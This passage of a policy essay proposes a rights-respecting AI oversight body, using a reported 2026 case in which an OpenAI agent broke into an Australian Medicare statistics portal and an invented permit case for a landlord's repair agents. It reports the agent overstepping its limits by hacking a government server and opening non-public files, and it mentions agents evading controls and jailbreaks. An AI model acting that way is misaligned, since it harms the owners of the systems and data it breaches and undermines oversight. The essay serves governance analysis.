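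The caseworker should also have to give Daniel reasons, whether or not she agrees with the system. If she tells him she refused his claim because his income was £2,400 a month, he can appeal on the ground that the system counted one payslip twice. But an AI system could write plausible reasons for a decision nobody had examined. The caseworker could record her own decision on a sample of claims before she sees the system's, which would make it harder to invent a justification afterwards.

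The city can test whether all this works by adding old claims with known errors to the caseworkers' files and counting how many errors they catch. Without this test, the city cannot tell whether caseworkers rarely overrule the system because it is accurate or because they have stopped checking. The planted errors might also keep caseworkers alert, since programmers did better just after a visible failure. Green would require this kind of evidence before an agency adopts an algorithm. If the caseworkers miss most of the planted errors, the city should decide refusals without the system until it has a check that works.

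## What a rights-respecting oversight body would need

Governments depend on somebody telling them when an AI system has done something wrong. In 2026 the Australian government waited almost twelve weeks for OpenAI to report that one of its agents had broken into a public health website. The breach did little damage, but it exposed most of the gaps an oversight body would have to fill.

### The Medicare portal breach

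Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from a government institute. It then turned to a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The agent got the portal's server to carry out its instructions and opened non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, using emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament.

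| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email | 84 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, tells the public | 97 |

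A 72-hour reporting deadline like New York's would have brought the email forward by 26 days, to 15 August, but would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing in October that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). A duty to report therefore needs a duty to monitor alongside it. Kwon said OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, and that this had let it warn the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours (KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*).

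The government also lost time because staff checked the tip-off inbox once a day, and nearly 36 hours passed before anyone saw the email. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the home affairs minister, Tony Burke, has said attackers now exploit a newly detected vulnerability within about 10 hours, down from two and a half years. If he is even roughly right, an oversight body needs a desk staffed day and night, with a list of whom to call.

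Nobody outside OpenAI could easily check what the agent had seen. In its email, the company said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed credentials or patient records, but Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano* reports that the agent did consult credentials. The disagreement may only be over what counts as a credential, but an independent investigator with the transcripts could resolve it quickly.

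If the files had contained patient records, the patients would have waited more than three months to learn what had happened. *Toward Empowering AI Governance with Redress Mechanisms* describes redress as letting affected people contest decisions, change outcomes and seek compensation. A patient can't do any of this until she knows what happened. She would also want OpenAI to remove her record from the agent's transcripts before anyone used them to train another model, and she would need an authority that could order the removal.

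### Whether technical language pushes rights aside

Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI delayed because it wanted more facts first, and because staff "were thinking about this as a technical situation" and so looked for technical people to contact.

His second reason closely matches an argument Domino and Weedon made two weeks earlier in *Who Is AI Risk For?* (2026). They argue against treating risk as an objective property of AI models. People choose which risks to name and measure, and describing those risks in technical terms tends to lead them to seek technical fixes and leave responsibility with the laboratories that understand the models. Questions about who is accountable and what injured people can claim then get less attention. Domino and Weedon point out that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack excluded governance from its scope, although it described several human decisions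 that contributed to the attack.

In *The Developing Law of AI*, Kaminski makes a legal version of the criticism, arguing that risk regulation assumes society will use the technology and only needs to make minor adjustments to it. That approach suits harms that people can count and reduce, such as crashes, but is poorly suited to wrongs to dignity, privacy or equality. Even if a system has a low error rate and humiliates only one applicant in a thousand, that applicant still has grounds for complaint.

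The Medicare case supports Domino and Weedon on whom companies tell, but it gives less support to a general suspicion of technical work. Security staff had to find out which files the agent opened before anyone could say whether patients were affected, and the faster notice to New South Wales depended on an automatic alarm. Limits on memory, copies and money are open to the same criticism, because an inspector who only counts instances may never meet the people those instances deal with. An oversight body can avoid this problem if affected people take part in its assessments and can bring cases to it themselves.

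In November the Australian government announced a regulator for frontier AI companies and six duties for it to enforce, which Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists. Companies would have to secure their models, manage serious risks, admit independent evaluators, report incidents rapidly, publish their safety frameworks and keep up with new standards. These duties are useful, but none gives a claim to people harmed by a model. The government has not yet published a draft law, so it still has time to add such a claim.

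### What the body must be able to do

The body needs a legal mandate, partly because the proportionality test requires clear law and partly because informal concern does not trigger an investigation. HeadTopics reports that the agent in the Medicare case broke no current Australian law, and that the federal police did not investigate because nobody had formally reported a crime. A statute should let the body open a case on its own initiative. It should also cover models that companies use only internally, like the agent in that case.

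Inspectors need access to the models, their records and the environments where companies test them. Türk asked for independent verification with this access. The Medicare agent ran without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so an inspector who examined only the public versions would have learned little about it.

The agency needs technical staff, even though no agency could match a company's resources. In the week before the hearing, OpenAI said it was spending over $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data for past incidents, using about 7,000 processors. At that rate, a year's search would cost more than $180 million. The agency should be able to choose the search terms, order the company to run the search and check a sample of the results, rather than run the search itself. This takes a few dozen good engineers who know enough to notice when the company has searched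 for the wrong thing.

A company should have to report an incident to the body within a fixed time of having reasonable grounds to suspect it, even if the company is still investigating. Kwon himself told the hearing that it is better to inform people with partial information. A first report could be three sentences long, with corrections to follow. The company should also have to notify the owner of the affected system, and the body should make sure individuals are told if their data or safety is at risk.

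Finally, the body has to be able to suspend a system, because a fine comes too late to stop an agent that is still running. Suspension is also the power most likely to hurt bystanders, such as a hospital that relies on the same model another customer has misused. A suspension order should therefore cover only as much of the service as necessary to remove the danger, such as one customer's account or one tool.

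### What must restrain the body

In June 2026 a US government export control directive led Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5, a model it had just released. Officials feared that a *jailbreak*, a way of getting a model to bypass its safeguards, could give users access to its hacking abilities. Anthropic disputed this, and the government later lifted the restrictions. Domino and Weedon note that the government had given no clear process or standard of evidence. Users who lost access to the model had no way to find out whether the officials were right about the danger.

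A suspension order should state its legal ground, the evidence and why a milder step would not be enough. The body should publish these reasons, withholding only details that would help an attacker. Other companies can then see what the rule means in practice.

A court should be able to review every refusal, condition and suspension. In an emergency the body could act before a court reviews the case, but its order should lapse after 72 hours unless a judge extends it. Without that time limit, a company would have to sue to get its service back, and a small one might close before the hearing. Permits and general rules should also expire, but after years rather than hours, so that the body has to show that they are still necessary.

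The body would need to be independent of both AI companies and the government. Companies should pay for it through a levy that parliament sets, so that they cannot bargain over its budget. Ministers should appoint its head for a fixed term and be able to dismiss her only for misconduct, because a government may want to look tough after a scandal but also wants investment. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* describes the Australian government as keen for American AI companies to invest in research in Australia. The state also uses a lot of AI itself, so the body will sometimes have to inspect the police or the tax office.

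Remedies need their own budget. An injured person should be able to complain to the body free of charge, get an order that corrects the harm, and still sue for compensation. The NYU Center on International Cooperation (2026) observes that people will enforce AI rules through local courts, with help from legal aid and community justice workers. If a country trains model inspectors but doesn't train legal aid lawyers in AI law, most people will be unable to use their right to a remedy.

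### Who should be answerable

Three parties could be responsible for an agent: the company that trained its model, the operator that runs it, and the large developer as a whole. In the Medicare case, OpenAI was all three. Usually they differ, and the law has to decide which duties each party's conduct triggers.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue for regulating large developers. Their sample law would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general AI research and development in the past year, or plans to do so this year. They estimate that only five to ten American companies develop frontier systems. The law would address a covered company's conduct as a whole, including its security, its treatment of internal models and its checks on its own staff.

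They give several reasons to regulate developers rather than models. A company can let a rival steal a valuable training method, or quietly abolish its safety committee, without changing any model. Two models can also be dangerous together, such as a skilled agent that knows nothing about pathogens and a weak model trained on secret biological data. Both could pass if regulators examined them separately. A law that applies only once a developer finds a dangerous property also gives the developer a reason not to look for one.

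Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks. Once a drug leaves the factory, its maker's later conduct rarely makes it riskier, so regulators can approve it as a product. A bank's safe product can become dangerous overnight if the bank is mismanaged. An AI service resembles the bank's product because its safety depends on continuous monitoring. Regulating the company rather than each product also avoids having to decide when an updated model counts as new. A covered company would regularly report the capabilities and dangerous tendencies it had found in any of its systems, and would report major decisions between those regular reports.

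A company might try to avoid oversight by splitting into ten firms that each spend $900 million. Courts and regulators already treat companies under common control as one for some purposes, and with so few candidates the split would be obvious. The harder problem is that dangerous abilities may spread to models far behind the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to this. They think strict rules on possessing models would seriously threaten personal liberty, and they would rather invest heavily in making critical infrastructure harder to attack.

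The proposal's main advantage for human rights is that it would subject few people to inspection. It would put engineers in a handful of headquarters and leave private computers alone. But it would miss an operator that downloads a published model, spends nothing on research and runs 100,000 instances. Operators therefore need their own duties, which should depend on what they let an agent remember, copy and spend.

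That suggests dividing responsibility according to what each party controls. The large developer should answer for its organisation and internal systems, a model's maker for defects that a customer could not have found, and the operator for memory, instances and accounts. A victim should not have to work out who was at fault before claiming. She could sue the operator, who is usually easiest to identify, and the operator could recover the damages from the developer if the model was defective.

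### Who should inspect

A public agency can compel access, and voters can hold the government responsible for the agency's failures. But agencies are slow to hire and to change their methods. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) argues that a central regulator would adapt poorly to such a fast-moving technology. It proposes that the government license several private bodies, which would compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance. Developers could choose whether to join one. If the body certified that a developer met a heightened standard of care, the developer would be protected from tort claims (claims for compensation) over harm its customers cause by misusing its models.

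A private body could let rival developers share safety findings without breaking competition law. Competition between inspectors could produce better tests, but it could also produce easier ones, because developers will prefer a lenient certifier. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this. The most important protection would probably be for the public agency to assign certifiers to developers and pay the certifiers from a common fund. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their products, and those agencies rated many risky products as safe.

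The liability shield is a more serious problem. A pensioner who loses her savings to a fraudster using a certified agent may never find the fraudster, and under this plan she could not sue the developer instead. Ball could reply that a developer who meets a high standard of care would often win such a case anyway, but that doesn't help her if the certifier made a mistake. A state that adopts the plan should make certified developers pay into a compensation fund. The shield would not have covered the Medicare breach, since no customer misused anything.

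Embedded evaluators, whom Amodei wants inside every frontier company, would see problems sooner than either. One working at OpenAI might have asked about the message boards that its agents were already improvising in May. METR's team arrived only after the Hugging Face attack. But evaluators who spend years in one company make friends there, and a company that issues their passes can withdraw them. Under their contracts, the public agency should employ them, rotate them between companies every year or two, and let them report to it without asking the company.

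Oversight can combine private bodies that test models, embedded evaluators who warn of problems, and a public authority, if the state keeps the decisions that affect rights. Only the public authority, subject to review by a court, should be able to refuse a permit or suspend a service.

### Capture, secrecy and political misuse

*Capture* happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it supervises. The danger is high in AI because most people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them. Capture can occur without bribery or bad intentions. *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* warns that risk management is developing to fit the workflows of large companies and their technical experts, and will not reduce harm enough. It would help to make inspectors wait before joining a company they supervised, and to let tenants, patients and trade unions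 challenge a permit in court, because a captured agency will not challenge its own decisions. These measures would not remove the risk, which is a reason to favour simple rules that outsiders can check, such as a limit on an account's balance.

Companies fear that inspectors will leak weights or training methods, while the public may fear that they will hide embarrassing findings. Inspectors can examine weights on the company's premises and take nothing away. The body's reasons can be published, with a sealed annex that only a judge can read. Governments like secrecy as well. Australian staff worried that OpenAI would announce the Medicare breach before the government was ready, and the minister released the documents only after Senator Fatima Payman asked for them. An oversight body should have to report to parliament on a fixed date, whether or not anyone asks.

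The worst misuse would be political, such as a government suspending the assistant that opposition campaigners use or threatening a developer whose chatbot criticises the president. No design fully prevents this, because a government that ignores its courts will also ignore a regulator's statute. In a country where courts still work, fixed grounds, an evidence requirement and the 72-hour limit would make abuse slower and easier to see. Having no AI regulator may be worse, because the US government could restrict Fable 5 without one by using a power meant for exports.

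### An application for fifty repair agents

Calder Homes, an invented company, manages 6,000 rented flats. It wants an AI agent to take repair requests from tenants, remember each flat's history, book plumbers and electricians, and pay them. The agent would run on a model that Calder rents from a large developer. Calder asks for 50 instances because hundreds of boilers fail in a cold week.

Under the country's law, which is also invented, an operator needs an individual permit if an agent combines lasting memory, more than 20 instances and an account it can spend from. Smaller operators register online and accept standard conditions. The threshold keeps the system workable, because if 20,000 firms needed individual permits and each took an inspector three days, the work would occupy about 270 inspectors for a year.

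#### The impact assessment

Calder writes the assessment with its tenants' association. They first ask whether Calder should use an agent at all. The tenants accept the agent for most repairs but want a phone line staffed by people, because some tenants are frail or speak little English.

The tenants then consider each of the agent's properties. Calder's managers had planned to store in its memory a target of keeping repair costs under £50,000 a week. The tenants point out that an agent could meet the target by postponing repairs for people who rarely complain. Notes about who complains often could also reach the office that renews leases. Fifty instances of the agent could repeat one mistake in hundreds of homes before anyone noticed. A fraudster could send the agent a false invoice with new bank details.

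Inspectors test the agent with invented tenants and contractors, so no real person's data leave Calder. They send it 300 invoices, many of them false, and it pays none wrongly. This result can't exclude an error rate just under 1 per cent, because an agent that wrongly paid 1 per cent of invoices would still have about a 5 per cent chance of making no errors in 300 independent trials (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Calder pays about 250 invoices a week, so even that rate could mean two wrong payments a week, and real fraudsters may be more inventive than the inspectors. The permit therefore has to limit the damage from errors that testing missed.

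#### The conditions

| Property | Condition |
|---|---|
| Memory | Repair histories stay with the flat. Notes about a tenant expire three months after she leaves, unless she has a claim. A spending target lapses after 30 days unless a named manager renews it, and it never applies to heating, water or electrical safety. |
| Instances | Each instance has its own credential. Helpers count towards the 50 and cannot start others. In a freeze, Calder may run 100 for a week if it tells the regulator. Every quarter, it must show that it can stop them all within five minutes. |
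| Payment account | A named director holds the account. The balance may not exceed £10,000. A person approves any repair above £500, counting instalments together, and any new or changed bank details. |

The average repair costs £200, so £10,000 covers one working day of repairs. A fraud that emptied the account would cost Calder £10,000, not its annual repair budget of £2.6 million. About one repair in 20 costs more than £500, so a manager has roughly a dozen large payments to check each week. She has time to read those properly, which few reviewers can do when they face hundreds.

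Tenants can read and delete the agent's notes about them. The agent may record health information, such as the need for a powered oxygen machine, only with the tenant's explicit consent. The leasing office cannot access complaints, and neither Calder nor the developer may train a model on the notes. A sealed log records which instance used which note. Inspectors can count instances and payments without reading any of this. They need a judge's order to open a tenant's notes, and may not pass them to the immigration or tax authorities.

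#### The decision and the appeals

The regulator has 30 days to decide. It grants the permit for two years but refuses to let the agent add new contractors on its own. It publishes its reasons without the security details. Calder can ask a different official to review the refusal within 14 days, and can then go to a tribunal. Calder might argue for a milder rule, under which the agent calls the number in the public register of electricians before adding anyone. The regulator would have to explain why that would not work. If it could not, the tribunal should order a trial of the milder rule.

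The tenants' association has the same right of appeal. It could argue that three months is too long to keep notes about former tenants, and it should be able to do so before anyone is harmed.

Suppose that in January the agent leaves Ivy, who is 81, without heating for nine days. She rings the telephone line, where a member of staff has the authority to send an engineer that afternoon. She then complains to the regulator. The log shows that an instance postponed her repair because of the spending target, which Calder had wrongly applied to heating. The regulator orders Calder to find everyone else whose heating repair the agent postponed. Ivy claims compensation in a local court with a legal aid lawyer, and Calder pays because it set the target. If the model had ignored a correct instruction, Calder could try to recover the money from the developer.

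If the regulator finds 80 instances running without notice, it can suspend the extra 30 immediately and keep the rest working. If nobody can explain where they came from, it may have to stop all 80. The telephone line then matters even more, because without it the safety order would leave tenants with no repairs service in winter.

### What a capability cap would have done for Calder's tenants

A training cap of 10²⁷ operations would not have affected Calder's model, which took 9 × 10²⁴, less than a hundredth of that amount. Under that cap, Calder could have run 5,000 instances, kept every complaint for ever and given the agent its whole annual budget. Calder would have saved the weeks it spent on the application, but Ivy would have had no log to support her claim.

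A cap low enough to stop Calder's model, say 5 × 10²⁴, would also have banned it for every translator and student. Calder could still have built its agent on a weaker model, with the same memory, 50 instances and account. A weaker model would be less able to evade controls, but it might misread more invoices.

The permit, like other limits on memory, copies and money, would not stop the model from answering a Calder employee who asked how to make a virus more contagious. Its conditions could also become unreliable if the developer replaced the model with a much more capable one in the second year. The inspectors' 300 invoices would then be weak evidence of how the new agent behaves, and it might find ways around the account rules that the old one could not. Calder should therefore have to tell the regulator before it switches models, and the regulator should be able to repeat the tests before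 the permit expires.
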